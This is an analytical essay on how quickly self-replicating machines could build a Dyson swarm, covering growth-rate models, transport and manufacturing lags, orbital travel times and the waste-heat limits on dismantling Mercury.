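Sandberg also considered a swarm built as part of an ordinary human economy growing at 2% a year, and expected it to take 250 years. His own formula gives 2,500 years, since it requires 50 e-folding times of about 50 years each, so he seems to have made a tenfold arithmetic error. If growth starts from today's power instead of a few hundred square metres of collectors, the answer is about 1,500 years.

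### Whether the growth rate would stay constant

Sandberg derived his growth rate from the energy needed to build a collector and the power it delivers. Nachtrieb and Smith instead assumed a growth rate based on recent history, so their 200-year estimate depends on a trend in data centres continuing until the Sun is enclosed.

The trend applies to a small part of the world's energy use. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about 0.3% of the world's 633 exajoules, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Nachtrieb and Smith's figure of 200 years assumes that all energy use grows at 15% a year from the start. Counting only data centres at first would add about 40 years, so the problem is not serious.

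A possible slowdown in growth matters more. The same IEA report gives growth of 17% in 2025 and projects 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, or about 14% a year. The IEA has projected around 1,200 terawatt-hours for 2035, which implies growth of only about 5% a year after 2030. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the agency expects near-term limits for reasons including slow grid connections and shortages of memory chips, chip packaging and power equipment. If growth ran at 15% for ten years and 5% after that, reaching the Sun's output would take about 600 years.

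Total world energy use has grown far more slowly. UA.News' *Cooling demand surpasses heating demand for first time* gives the IEA's figure of 1.5% a year since 2019. At that rate, the same growth would take about 2,000 years.

Nachtrieb and Smith list several factors that could slow growth, including rising electricity prices and more efficient computing. Their main conclusion still holds, because any steady growth reaches the Sun's output in a time that is short by astronomical standards. Their 200-year figure is much weaker as a forecast. It could also be too long, because today's data centres depend on human builders, human permits and factories that cannot copy themselves, and a self-improving intelligence with its own robots might not be limited by any of these. The recent growth rate of data centres is therefore poor evidence of how fast such machines would multiply.

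When the growth rate varies, the total time is the sum of the 44 doubling times, so one slow doubling can take longer than all the others combined. If 43 doublings took a month each and one took 20 years, the whole expansion would take nearly 24 years. An average growth rate would hide this delay, so looking for the slowest doublings is more useful than debating the typical one.

### What a limit on energy leaves out

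Sandberg's formula includes the energy used to make collectors but not the energy used to build the machines that make them. This omission would be small in a slowly growing economy, where the energy used to build a smelter is spread over decades of output. It matters more in an economy that multiplies every few days, because most smelters are only days old and have produced very little.

Binder measures this with a breakeven time, which is how long a machine must run before the energy that has passed through it equals the energy that went into building it. If T₀ is the e-folding time with free machines and b is the breakeven time, the true e-folding time T satisfies:

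T = T₀ × (1 + b ÷ T)

For the lightweight factories in Binder's design for solar power on Earth, the average breakeven time is about 15 days. Using 15 days in Sandberg's model lengthens the e-folding time from 37 hours to 5.7 days, and the 78 days to about nine months. Machines for use in space might be heavier or lighter than Binder's, but building them would still take energy.

Energy may not be the tightest limit for long. Binder calculated that if robots and computers did all the work, today's industries could double in about seven months at the fastest. If energy were also free, the doubling time would fall only to about five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

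The model also assumes that the machines reinvest all their power. If they reinvested half, all the times the model gives would double. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) reports a simulation in which a swarm sends part of its power to Earth and uses the rest to expand. With 99% of the power going into expansion, Earth receives 10 to 100 trillion watts after about 45 years. At 30%, exponential growth begins only after 115 years, and at 10% it has not begun after 125 years.

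Sandberg gives a reason to expect high reinvestment by comparing expansion to a wildfire, which tends to advance as fast as the fuel and wind allow because the parts that spread overtake the parts that do not. The comparison works for competing machines, but it works less well for a single intelligence that controls all of its own hardware and could choose to use its power for thinking instead of expansion.

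Finally, in the formula a new collector starts work as soon as the energy to build it has been spent. But Sandberg put the natural time for moving material across a distance like that between the Earth and the Sun at about a year. A swarm growing at his rate could be finished in less than a quarter of that time.

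## How transport and processing delays slow the growth

Before a new solar collector can start work, machines have to dig up and refine the material, shape it and fly the finished collector into orbit. This creates a lag between using energy to build a machine and that machine starting to work. Sandberg's 78-day model leaves out the lag. An earlier model, which he built with Stuart Armstrong, sets it at five years, and in that model it takes 31 years to dismantle a planet with an eighteenth of the Earth's mass.

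### Armstrong and Sandberg's model of Mercury

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) wanted to show how easily a civilisation could send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. The easier this is, the more puzzling the absence of alien visitors becomes. With 30-gram replicators, the launches would use at most about six hours of a Dyson swarm's power, so building the swarm would take far longer than using it. For the construction stage, they drew on Bradbury's unpublished analysis of how to take planets apart.

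Their swarm orbits at about Mercury's distance from the Sun, where a full sphere has an area of 4.2 × 10^22 square metres. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over that area, comes to 3.92 kilograms per square metre, or a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. They considered this ample, and expected the real collectors to be much thinner films stretched over stiff struts. The model has five assumptions:

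1. A third of the sunlight that falls on the collectors reaches Mercury as useful power.
2. The work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury itself.
3. A tenth of the available energy throws material into space, for instance with mass drivers, which are electromagnetic tracks that launch material without rockets. The rest goes into breaking chemical bonds and reprocessing, or is lost. Lifting a kilogram off the surface takes about nine megajoules.
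4. Turning the material into collectors and placing them in the right orbits takes five years.
5. Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years. The power supply at first rises in five-year steps, which gradually smooth out into exponential growth.

Armstrong and Sandberg described their assumptions as conservative, though they knew some would stop holding as the work progressed. For example, placing collectors would get harder as the orbits filled up, while lifting material would get easier as the planet shrank. They thought such details mattered little, because exponential growth would complete the swarm in a small number of cycles of mining, processing and placing. They seem right about the number of cycles, but the total time also depends on how long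 each cycle lasts. They assumed five years and defended that figure only by noting that it is much longer than Mercury's 88-day orbit.

### Growth with a lag

A short equation shows how much the lag matters. Let A be the area of working collectors, and T the energy payback time. Without a lag, the area grows at the rate A/T. With a lag L, the collectors that start work today are those that the swarm paid for a time L ago, when it was smaller:

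dA/dt = A(t − L) ÷ T

Now suppose that the swarm grows exponentially at a rate r, so that A is proportional to exp(rt). The left side is then rA. On the right, the swarm of a time L ago was smaller than today's by a factor of exp(rL). Cancelling A and rearranging gives:

rT × exp(rL) = 1

The e-folding time is 1/r. If L is zero, this is the payback time T, as in Sandberg's model. Otherwise it is L ÷ W(L/T), where W(y), the Lambert function, is the number x for which x × exp(x) equals y. When y is large, W grows only about as fast as a logarithm, so with a long lag the e-folding time is nearly proportional to L and hardly depends on T.

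Sandberg estimates a payback time of 37 hours and a transport lag of one year. The lag is 237 times the payback time, and W(237) is about 4.07, so the e-folding time with the lag is a year divided by 4.07, or about 90 days. The 50 e-foldings that took 78 days without the lag therefore take about 12 years.

Each batch of collectors takes a year to arrive, and in that year the swarm grows about 58-fold. The collectors arriving today were therefore produced with the energy of a swarm 1/58 the present size, so the swarm grows at 1/58 of the rate that the payback time alone would allow.

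### Applying the equation to Mercury

This calculation uses Armstrong and Sandberg's inputs but does not appear in their paper. At Mercury's distance, each square metre of collector receives about 9,000 watts. A third of this arrives as useful power, and a tenth of that power, or 300 watts, goes into lifting material. Each square metre of collector needs 3.92 kilograms of material, which takes 35 megajoules to lift. It therefore takes about 32 hours to supply the energy used to lift its own material, close to the figure in Sandberg's later model.

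In the five years before the first new collectors start work, the original square kilometre of panels could supply enough energy to build about 1,350 square kilometres of them. Growth is therefore much faster than if the area only doubled every five years. The equation gives an e-folding time of about 11 months. Growing from one square kilometre to the full swarm takes 38 e-foldings, or about 35 years.

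Two corrections bring this closer to the published result. The first panels get no added power from new collectors for five years, which adds a little under two years to the total. The last material also leaves Mercury five years before it starts working as collectors, so the planet is gone five years before the swarm is complete. With both corrections, dismantling Mercury takes about 31 and a half years, three months more than Armstrong and Sandberg's figure. Sandberg later gave 40 years as their estimate for a complete swarm, which would fit if he added the last five years and rounded up.

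The close match suggests that the model did not count the energy for lifting the useless half of the planet. Including it would double the time needed to recover the energy used, but add only about four years. The table shows the effects of varying the lag and the energy separately.

| Lag | Energy for each collector | E-folding time | Time to dismantle Mercury |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | As assumed | 32 hours | 52 days |
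| 1 month | As assumed | 13 days | 16 months |
| 88 days (one orbit of Mercury) | As assumed | 29 days | 2.9 years |
| 1 year | As assumed | 88 days | 8.6 years |
| 5 years | As assumed | 11 months | 31.5 years |
| 5 years | Ten times as much | 17 months | 50 years |
| 5 years | A tenth as much | 8 months | 22 years |

Raising the energy needed from 0.1 to 10 times the assumed amount only slightly more than doubles the time, whereas removing the lag shortens it by a factor of over 200. The 31 years therefore come almost entirely from the assumed five-year delay, and are a poor guide to how long Mercury would last if machines could place collectors within a few months.

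The very short times in the upper rows may be unrealistic, because the equation doesn't limit how much material the machines can handle at once. Even in the five-year case, the machines would end up launching about 77 kilograms a second for each square metre of Mercury's original surface, and the ground would be sinking by more than a centimetre a second. thequantummilkman objects that the equipment might melt well before then.

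### How long it takes to make a machine

Part of the lag is manufacturing time. One of Sandberg's posts in *What kinds of grand futures are there?* estimates it from a survey of living things and machines by the nanotechnologists Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas. Across almost 25 orders of magnitude of mass, the time a replicator takes to copy itself is roughly 10^7 seconds multiplied by the fourth root of its mass in kilograms. By this rule, a bacterium copies itself in about half an hour and a 100-tonne factory in 5.6 years.

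Sandberg used the rule to estimate how long replicators would need to convert enough material for a light Dyson swarm. He got 32 hours with bacterium-sized machines and 378 years with 100-tonne ones, but accepted that the lower figure was not feasible because such tiny machines would run out of energy and raw material first. He also counted the doublings as if growth started from one kilogram in both cases. Starting from a single replicator of each size gives about 58 hours and 290 years.

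The rule is only approximate. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a fusion-powered probe that Freitas designed in 1980, with a 500-tonne replicator. The rule would give a copying time of about eight years for that mass, but Freitas estimated 500 years, largely because the probe gathered its fuel so slowly. Still, the trend is a good reason to prefer small machines. A self-improving intelligence could probably shorten manufacturing time more than travel time, which depends mainly on orbital mechanics.

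### Travel between orbits

The usual way to travel between two planets on little propellant is along half of an ellipse that touches both their orbits, a route the German scientist Walter Hohmann described in 1925. A spacecraft fires its engine to enter the ellipse, coasts, and fires again at the far end to match the speed of its destination. NASA gives the duration as 0.5 × a^1.5 years, where a is the average of the two orbits' distances from the Sun in astronomical units. One unit is the distance between the Earth and the Sun. For the Earth and Mars, a is 1.262, so the trip takes 0.709 years, or about eight and a half months.

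The travel times in the table come from this formula, which treats the orbits as circular and in the same plane. The light times for Jupiter, Saturn and Uranus are from schoolphysics' *Outer planets*. Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt, represents the whole belt.

| Starting point | To the Earth's orbit | To Mercury's orbit | Time for light from the Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 3.5 months | – | 3 minutes |
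| Mars | 8.5 months | 5.6 months | 13 minutes |
| Ceres | 1.3 years | 1.0 year | 23 minutes |
| Jupiter | 2.7 years | 2.3 years | 43 minutes |
| Saturn | 6.1 years | 5.5 years | 79 minutes |
| Uranus | 16 years | 15 years | 2.7 hours |
| Neptune | 31 years | 30 years | 4.2 hours |

Mission studies for Ceres give similar times. Universe Today's *A Novel Concept for a Multiplanetary Crewed Mission to Mars and Ceres* reports a simulated direct flight of about 473 days. Worden and Kennedy (2026), in *Project CERES*, surveyed every direct opportunity between 2032 and 2042 and found that a nuclear-heated rocket could make the trip in 1.0 to 1.3 years. An electric engine with a reactor of tens to hundreds of kilowatts would take four to ten years but use much less propellant, and they recommend it for bulk cargo that isn't urgent. Very little cargo would be non-urgent in an expansion that uses its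 own output to keep growing.

Good launch dates to Ceres occur only every 15 months, so a badly timed shipment could wait about as long as it travels. The total change of speed needed to get from low Earth orbit to low orbit around Ceres also varied between launch dates in the survey, from 10.2 to 14.1 kilometres a second, partly because the orbit of Ceres is tilted. These constraints would hamper a factory that supplied one planet. But a swarm spread all the way round the Sun would have gaps to fill in every direction, so material could leave for some part of it at almost any time.

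### The price of going faster

Hohmann's route is slow, and a faster one needs more energy. In plans for missions to Neptune, a faster flight also means carrying less cargo. The *Ice Giants Pre-Decadal Survey Mission Study Report* (2025) finds that a mission launched on one large rocket, NASA's Space Launch System, could put more than 5,000 kilograms into orbit around Neptune after a flight of 13 years. With a flight of about 11 years, it could deliver more than 1,700 kilograms, roughly a third as much.

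Planners measure launch energy by the square of the speed a spacecraft has left after escaping Earth. In *An L-class Multirole Observatory and Science Platform for Neptune*, McKevitt, Bulla and colleagues (2021) calculate that a direct flight to Neptune of 10 to 15 years needs about 180 km²/s², or 90 megajoules per kilogram, which was more than any launcher of the time could give their spacecraft. A spacecraft that swings past Jupiter can arrive sooner with less launch energy. *Return to the Kuiper Belt* (2018) lists flights that reach Neptune in 7.8 years with a launch energy below 120 km²/s², and in 6.6 years with one below 200 km²/s².

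Those last flights go past Neptune without stopping. Machines sent to mine a body or deliver material to it would have to brake. *Scientific rationale for Uranus and Neptune in situ explorations* (2017) notes that short trips almost always end in a fast arrival. A spacecraft then has to devote more of its mass to braking propellant.

Faster delivery might not speed up a swarm's growth, because halving the travel time quadruples the energy needed. Moving a kilogram across one astronomical unit in a year requires an average speed of 4.7 kilometres a second. It takes about 11 megajoules to reach that speed and another 11 to stop. Making the same trip in a month requires 57 kilometres a second and some 3,200 megajoules in all, which is 80 times the 40 megajoules that Sandberg allowed for lifting and melting a kilogram.

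Adding this transport energy to Sandberg's model changes both the time needed to recover the invested energy and the lag. Delivery in a year gives an e-folding time of 98 days, and shortening delivery to a month raises it to 153 days. A trip of three to four months gives the shortest e-folding time, about 63 days, and the whole project then takes between eight and nine years.

This estimate is crude because it leaves out the Sun's gravity, which matters a good deal at lower speeds. It also assumes that all the kinetic energy of a shipment is wasted on arrival. If catching stations converted that energy back into electricity, fast transport would use less net energy and the best trip would be shorter. Still, it seems robust that faster transport helps growth only up to a point, beyond which the extra energy it uses slows growth more than the shorter delay speeds it up.

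### Paying the delay once or in every generation

In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, five years pass before each new collector contributes to the next. Machines could avoid most of that delay by replicating where they land. If a seed factory lands on an asteroid and builds copies of itself using local rock and sunlight, only the first factory has to make the flight. Copies that stay on the asteroid are delayed only by manufacturing, unless they need an element or component that has to be shipped in.

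The difference is largest for Neptune. If collectors with Sandberg's 37-hour payback time needed material from Neptune in every generation, with a lag of 31 years, the e-folding time would be about four and a half years and the swarm would take about 220 years to build. If a seed factory made the trip once and then multiplied using local resources, the flight would add 31 years to the time local growth took. That growth would still need a source of energy, and sunlight at Neptune is weak.

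About 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight fall on Mercury, and thequantummilkman points out that panels on the ground could collect sunlight there before anything was launched. Machines that covered the surface first would complete nearly 17 of the 38 e-foldings without a launch. The five-year lag would apply only after that, so dismantling the planet would take about 17 years after the surface was covered, instead of 31 years from the start. If the ground machines doubled every few weeks, covering the surface would add only a year or two.

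Multiplying on the spot doesn't remove the lag altogether, because a planet's surface fills up and collectors then have to move into orbits around the Sun to find more light. In Sandberg's model, the energy for most of the collectors comes from collectors already in orbit. Some of the delay therefore has to recur, and 12 years is a better estimate for building a swarm than the one year in his post. That lower limit, hours of manufacturing and a year of dispersal, assumes a single dispersal at the end, which would be correct if the machines could make all the collectors before any of them left.

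Even the worst of these cases is well short of Bradbury's thousand years. For delay alone to stretch Sandberg's project that far, every generation would need a lag of about 170 years, more than five times as long as the slow trip from Neptune. Freitas's probe, which takes 500 years to make each copy, would far exceed that lag. Delay could therefore explain the thousand years only if the replicators took extremely long to build, because travel times within the solar system are too short.

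### Signals and coordination

Messages travel far faster than cargo. A minimum-energy flight from Neptune to Earth takes more than 60,000 times as long as a signal. Factories as far away as Neptune could start using a better smelter design the same day it appeared on Earth.

Signal delay would matter if one central mind had to approve every step. A digger on Triton that needed instructions from Earth would wait over eight hours for each reply, so a thousand requests made one after another would take nearly a year. The remedy is to put enough intelligence in or near the digger. A self-improving intelligence could presumably do this, though it might hesitate to create capable copies that it could not supervise closely. The delay would then result from its choice about control, and could last as long as it chose.

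Coordination could also take more work as the swarm grows. Each collector has to avoid those near it and follow general traffic rules, and these demands need not grow with the total number. If every machine had to track every other, the work would soon exceed their capacity, since a thousand machines form about 500,000 pairs and a million form about 500 billion. Armstrong and Sandberg list collisions and mutual shading among the drawbacks of a swarm, but do not consider them major difficulties, because workable orbit designs exist and the collectors would have ample energy for small corrections. Their confidence is hard to check, because the swarm would contain about 42 million billion collectors at one square kilometre each, and nobody has experience with anything similar.

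The growth equation shows that coordination would slow growth more by adding delay than by using power. With a 37-hour payback and a one-year lag, the e-folding time is 90 days. It would rise to only 104 days if coordination used half of all the power, and to 157 days if it used nine tenths. Crowded orbits or queues at the launchers would also raise it to 157 days if they doubled the lag to two years.

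## How waste heat limits the dismantling of a planet

Most of Armstrong and Sandberg's 31 years for dismantling Mercury comes from a delay, but waste heat would also hinder their machines before they finished. Every machine turns some of its energy into heat instead of useful work, and on a planet without air or water, almost all of that heat has to leave as radiation. The launchers would melt if they produced heat faster than they lost it.

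The Stefan–Boltzmann law, which the article *keeping it cool mining bitcoin in space* applies to computers in orbit, gives the most power that a hot surface can radiate:

power = σ × A × T⁴

Here A is the area in square metres, T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), and σ is 5.67 × 10^-8. A square metre radiates 57 kilowatts at 1,000 K and 16 times as much at 2,000 K.

### How hot Mercury would get

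Mercury's surface covers about 7.4 × 10^13 square metres. By thequantummilkman's calculation, it would have to reach 97,000 K to radiate away the Sun's entire output as heat. That is about 17 times as hot as the surface of the Sun. Because the temperature varies with the fourth root of the power, even a ten-thousandth of the Sun's output would heat Mercury's surface to 9,700 K.

Under Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, Mercury would be receiving roughly 5 × 10^23 watts, only part of the Sun's output, as the last of its material left. If the nine tenths of that power not used for launching all became heat on the planet, a surface of Mercury's original size would reach about 18,000 K.

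No known material stays solid near this temperature. The most heat-resistant material that thequantummilkman found, a carbide of tantalum and hafnium, melts at around 4,000 K. Mercury's rock and iron melt at up to about 2,000 K and boil at around 3,000 K. Electrical machinery fails at much lower temperatures, because silicon melts at about 1,690 K and iron stops being magnetic at about 1,040 K. Refrigerators could keep some parts cooler than the ground, but their hot sides would still have to stay solid, and running them would add more heat.

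The table shows how long dismantling Mercury would take if the surface had to stay at a given temperature. It assumes, as thequantummilkman does, that every joule used to lift material produces another joule of heat. The planet's binding energy is 1.80 × 10^30 joules, so the surface has to radiate the same amount.

| Surface temperature | Heat Mercury can radiate (watts) | Time with a constant surface | Time as the surface shrinks |
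|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 4.2 × 10^18 | 14,000 years | 23,000 years |
| 2,000 K | 6.7 × 10^19 | 850 years | 1,400 years |
| 3,000 K | 3.4 × 10^20 | 170 years | 280 years |
| 4,000 K | 1.1 × 10^21 | 50 years | 90 years |

The times in the last column account for the planet's radiating surface shrinking as machines remove material, which makes dismantling take two thirds longer. Removing only part of the planet would take much less time. At 2,000 K, removing the outermost 1% of its mass would take about 14 years.

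Heat would also turn exponential growth into a steady rate of launching. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, the launchers would reach any of these temperatures after roughly two decades, with nearly all of Mercury still in place. From then on, more collectors around the Sun would not speed up the mining, because the planet could not get rid of the extra heat.

### How much efficiency helps

The assumption that half the energy goes to waste matters as much as the temperature. If a share η of the delivered energy lifts material, each joule used for lifting produces (1 − η) ÷ η joules of waste heat. The next table keeps the surface constant and changes only η.

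| Share of energy that lifts material | Heat per joule of lifting | Time at 2,000 K | Time at 3,000 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 joules | 7,600 years | 1,500 years |
| 30% | 2.3 joules | 2,000 years | 390 years |
| 50% | 1 joule | 850 years | 170 years |
| 90% | 0.11 joules | 94 years | 19 years |
| 99% | 0.01 joules | 9 years | 20 months |
| 99.9% | 0.001 joules | 10 months | 2 months |

The top row matches Armstrong and Sandberg's own split if all the processing happened on Mercury. To finish in 31 years at 2,000 K, the machines would need to be about 96.5% efficient. Electric motors and launchers might reach that efficiency, but the figure also has to include the receivers that turn a beam from space into electricity.

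Lifting Mercury in Bradbury's 11 days would take an average of 1.9 × 10^24 watts, about 11 million times the sunlight that falls on the planet. Even if his receivers were 90% efficient, the top of his range, and the launchers wasted no energy, heat from the receivers would bring the surface to about 15,000 K. Keeping it at 2,000 K would require an overall efficiency of about 99.997%.

### Why size matters

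The heat from launching is proportional to a planet's binding energy, which grows with the fifth power of the radius. The surface that has to radiate this heat grows only with the square. Dividing one by the other shows that the heat-limited time grows with the cube of the radius. For a ball of density ρ and radius R, with a joule of waste for each joule of lifting and a surface that shrinks as the work goes on, it is:

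time = 4πGρ²R³ ÷ (9σT⁴)

Processing works differently, because melting or refining a kilogram of rock makes the same heat on any body. Call that heat q joules per kilogram. The total grows with the mass, and so with the cube of the radius, and dividing by the surface leaves a time proportional to the radius itself:

time = qρR ÷ (σT⁴)

Under this second rule, machines lower the ground at a constant speed whatever the size of the body. They would dig down just under a kilometre a year at 2,000 K, with 9 megajoules of heat per kilogram and rock as dense as the Moon's.

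| Body | Radius (km) | Time at 2,000 K, launching heat only | Time at 2,000 K, processing heat only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 6,371 | 26,000 years | 11,000 years |
| Mercury | 2,440 | 1,400 years | 4,200 years |
| Moon | 1,737 | 190 years | 1,800 years |
| Ceres | 470 | 19 months | 320 years |
| Asteroid 10 km across | 5 | about a minute | 4 years |
| Asteroid 1 km across | 0.5 | under a second | 5 months |

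The figure for the Earth assumes that nobody needs its surface to stay habitable, which would limit the heat far more tightly.

Heat from launching material is therefore a problem on planets and large moons but hardly exists on asteroids. Processing times look worse, at least for Ceres, but they assume that all the work happens on the surface of a single ball, which is easy to avoid on a small body. Leitl pointed out in 1999 that machines on an asteroid could move material out to the rim instead of launching it, which would flatten the body and increase its surface area. Breaking the ten-kilometre asteroid into a thousand pieces a kilometre across would cut its processing time from four years to five months, and smaller pieces would take even less time.

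Small bodies are also colder when dismantling begins. A rocky planet holds heat from its formation and from radioactive decay. *Small and full of extremes*, an article about Mercury from the German space agency DLR, explains that the crust acts as a barrier to this heat and that smaller bodies lose it faster. Armstrong and Sandberg were unsure how machines would cool Mercury's core during dismantling, but they suggested that its heat might help power the project.

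### Whether so much power could reach Mercury

Some critics think the power could never reach Mercury. In a forum discussion of the paper, one commenter argued that Armstrong and Sandberg's plan broke the second law of thermodynamics, which forbids heat from flowing by itself from a cooler body to a hotter one. The argument starts from the fact that no arrangement of mirrors and lenses can make a spot brighter than the surface of the light's source. If one could, sunlight would heat the spot until it was hotter than the Sun, and an engine running between the two would produce free energy forever.

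Mirrors could at most make Mercury's whole sky as bright as the Sun. The planet would then receive the Sun's output multiplied by the square of the ratio of Mercury's radius to the Sun's. The Sun is about 285 times as wide as Mercury, so the limit is about 4.7 × 10^21 watts. The commenter took the Sun to be half a million times as wide and got a limit of about 10^15 watts, which cannot be right because ordinary sunlight already brings Mercury more than a hundred times as much.

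This is still about a hundredth of what Armstrong and Sandberg's plan calls for near the end, so the objection would be serious if the plan relied on mirrors aimed at Mercury. One of the two authors replied that it did not. The preprint mentions large mirrors, which may have caused the confusion, but these focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells out in the swarm. The engines or cells turn the light into useful work, which the swarm can then beam elsewhere.

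Converting the light to electricity does make a difference, although the commenter argued that it doesn't, because the second law covers every method of concentrating heat. A solar cell or heat engine turns part of the sunlight into electricity and releases the rest as heat at the collector. Because of that waste heat, the electricity can heat a target to any temperature without breaking the second law. A welding arc that runs on solar panels, for example, can be hotter than the surface of the Sun.

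Aiming the beams doesn't look like a fundamental problem either. Green laser light from a one-metre mirror on the far side of Mercury's orbit would spread to a spot about 140 kilometres across, on a planet 4,900 kilometres wide. Microwaves with a ten-centimetre wavelength would need a dish about six kilometres across to keep the beam within the planet's width. The Sun would block some direct paths, but relays could send the beams around it.

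The commenter then raised a second objection, that the machinery on Mercury would melt without enormous radiators, whose area he put at more than a billion times Mercury's surface. Radiating the Sun's whole output would take about 90 million times the surface at 1,000 K and about a million times at 3,000 K. His number is too high for machines that can work at those temperatures, but the problem is real. For machinery that wastes much of its power, it is also the stricter of the two limits, since mirrors at their theoretical best could heat the ground to nearly 5,800 K, hot enough to melt everything on it.

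### Leitl's objections and Bradbury's answers

Leitl had made much the same point in 1999. When Bradbury defended the 11 days, he said that speed was limited by the thinness of the collectors and the time needed to position them, adding only that cooling "may" become a further constraint. Leitl replied that cooling was the real bottleneck, and a very strict one. He doubted that delicate machinery could survive even ten times Mercury's normal sunlight, and told Bradbury that he must be hiding "at least a few big envelopes" of calculation. The next day Bradbury admitted that he had glossed over the matter and answered the objections in turn.

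| Leitl's objection | Bradbury's answer |
|---|---|
| A planet's surface can tolerate only so much power. | Beam the power at one wavelength, which receivers convert efficiently, and enlarge the surface with radiators on diamond towers. |
| The coils of the launchers would get very hot. | Send their heat first into the planet, then into the departing cargo, and finally into radiators. |
| Hot cargo can carry away only a limited amount of heat. | Launch molten rock in pods with a frozen skin, or in heat-resistant crucibles, and let it cool in space. |
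| Nobody could catch a stream of vaporised planet, so most of the material would be lost. | Catch it far from the planet, on thin surfaces cool enough for it to condense. |
| Asteroids would be much easier. | Agreed in part, but they get less sunlight, so growth there would start more slowly. |

Bradbury thought the problem looked solvable because there were three or four possible solutions. He did not calculate how the heat would divide among them, but said that somebody should. His list still covers most of the ideas that later writers have proposed, so each solution on it is worth checking.

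### Putting the heat into the planet or the cargo

Bradbury's first choice was to put the heat into the planet, but Mercury can't hold much. Warming the whole planet by 1,500 degrees would absorb about 2.5 × 10^29 joules, using thequantummilkman's figure of 500 joules to warm a kilogram by one degree. That is a seventh of the binding energy, so if the machines were 50% efficient, the planet would absorb only a seventh of their waste heat. The true share is lower because the interior is already hot. At the Sun's full power, the planet would warm by more than two degrees a second and melt in about 20 minutes, rather than the few hours that thequantummilkman allowed.

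Getting the heat into the planet's interior is even harder. Heat spreads through about 25 metres of solid rock in ten years, so the surface would melt long before the deep interior got any warmer. Machines would have to pump the heat down through wells or stir the planet.

Hot cargo could carry away all the waste heat if launching were efficient enough. A kilogram of rock or iron that starts cool and leaves at about 2,000 K, partly molten, carries away between one and two megajoules. At 50% efficiency, launching a kilogram of Mercury produces an average of 5.4 megajoules of waste heat, and 9 megajoules for the first layers, so Leitl was right that the cargo could take only a fraction of it. But at 90% efficiency, the average drops to 0.6 megajoules per kilogram, and the cargo could take all of it. The heat limit would then disappear, because launching faster would also remove heat faster.

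The receivers and launchers would need a combined efficiency of 90%, so receivers that were 90% efficient would require perfect launchers. The machines would also have to do their refining elsewhere. The method works best in the cool crust. Much of Mercury's deep interior is already close to 2,000 K, so rock from there could absorb little more heat before it boiled, although it would carry away the heat it already held.

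### Building radiators

Radiators could in principle be as large as the job requires. Dismantling Mercury in 31 years at 50% efficiency would mean shedding an average of 1.8 × 10^21 watts of waste heat. At 1,000 K, this would require a radiating area about 440 times Mercury's surface, which is the area of the outer side of a shell about 51,000 kilometres in radius. At Bradbury's figure of one kilogram per square metre, the shell would have one ten-millionth of Mercury's mass.

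Carrying the heat up to the shell would be much harder than finding the material for the shell. If a kilogram of coolant carries one megajoule on each trip, the machines must circulate more than five kilograms of coolant for every kilogram they launch. That is nearly two trillion tonnes of coolant a second. Bradbury's answer also relies on surfaces that radiate with more than 99% efficiency, but the times in the tables are already calculated for 100%, so better surfaces would not shorten them.

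Leitl and Bradbury both wanted to use "beanstalks", towers so tall that their tops are in space. Launchers at the top would face a cold sky instead of hot ground, which Leitl considered their main attraction. The usual design is a cable hanging from a satellite whose orbit matches the planet's rotation. Leitl thought Mercury was probably small enough for one, but the planet turns so slowly that this orbit would be about 240,000 kilometres from its centre, slightly beyond the region where its gravity can hold a satellite against the Sun's pull. The towers would therefore have to stand on the ground, which would be melting or disappearing.

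An orbital ring might be a better support. It is a band of material that circles the planet fast enough to stay up and uses magnets to hold a stationary platform above it. thequantummilkman suggests hanging a network of heat exchangers from such rings, but doesn't know how much energy it would take to keep them stable.

### Boiling the planet

The most drastic way around the heat limit is to stop protecting the surface. If no machines stand on the planet, its temperature need not be limited, and a hotter planet radiates heat faster. In the Orion's Arm scenario, the planet becomes a kind of miniature star in the last stage of dismantling, and machines collect the cooled vapour at a distance.

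However, vapour has to move at about 4.3 kilometres a second to escape from Mercury. At 97,000 K, an average iron atom would travel at about 6 kilometres a second and a silicon atom at 8.6. Because speed varies with only the eighth root of the power, thequantummilkman suggests that a 256th of the Sun's output might be enough. That would halve the speeds, so the average silicon atom would just reach escape speed and the average iron atom would not, although the fastest atoms of both would escape. Even that fraction is 1.5 × 10^24 watts, which requires a swarm that is already well on the way to completion, so the method can't help much with building one.

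A large enough sphere of collectors would partly answer Leitl's question about catching the vapour. Bradbury proposed placing the collectors about 100,000 kilometres from Mercury, where each square metre would catch a kilogram a second. This is too close, because iron releases about 6 megajoules per kilogram when it condenses. A collector would have to run at about 3,200 K to radiate that heat, and iron doesn't normally condense at that temperature. At about 400,000 kilometres, the collectors could run at 1,500 K. Bradbury's flow of 10^17 kilograms a second was also too low for his own schedule by a factor of about three and a half. Correcting this increases the radius to about 770,000 kilometres, which is still small compared with Mercury's distance from the Sun.

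He also described a sphere of diamond radiators 20 million kilometres in radius. It could radiate the Sun's entire output at about 1,075 K, which fits his claim that diamond could survive there. But vapour moving at ten kilometres a second would take 23 days to reach it, twice as long as he allowed for the whole job.

Other violent methods work less well. Hitting Mercury with Ceres on the easiest route from the asteroid belt would supply only 6 or 7% of the binding energy, and most of that would become heat. Blasting rock off with antimatter would let the planet cool at high temperature between explosions, because there would be no equipment in place to melt, but somebody would first have to make the antimatter. Another of thequantummilkman's suggestions is to spin the planet apart with light pressure, using the Sun's whole output for 11 years. Almost none of the light's energy would go into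 the spin, and if the surface absorbed just 1% of it, the planet would reach about 31,000 K.

### Moving the work into orbit

A simpler approach is to launch raw rock and refine it in orbit, where each small factory can radiate its heat directly into space. This would keep the heat of refining off the planet, and refining a kilogram of rock can produce more heat than launching it from Mercury. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, nine tenths of the power goes to work other than lifting, and much of that power use could move off the planet. But the launchers would also have to lift the half of the material that is useless.

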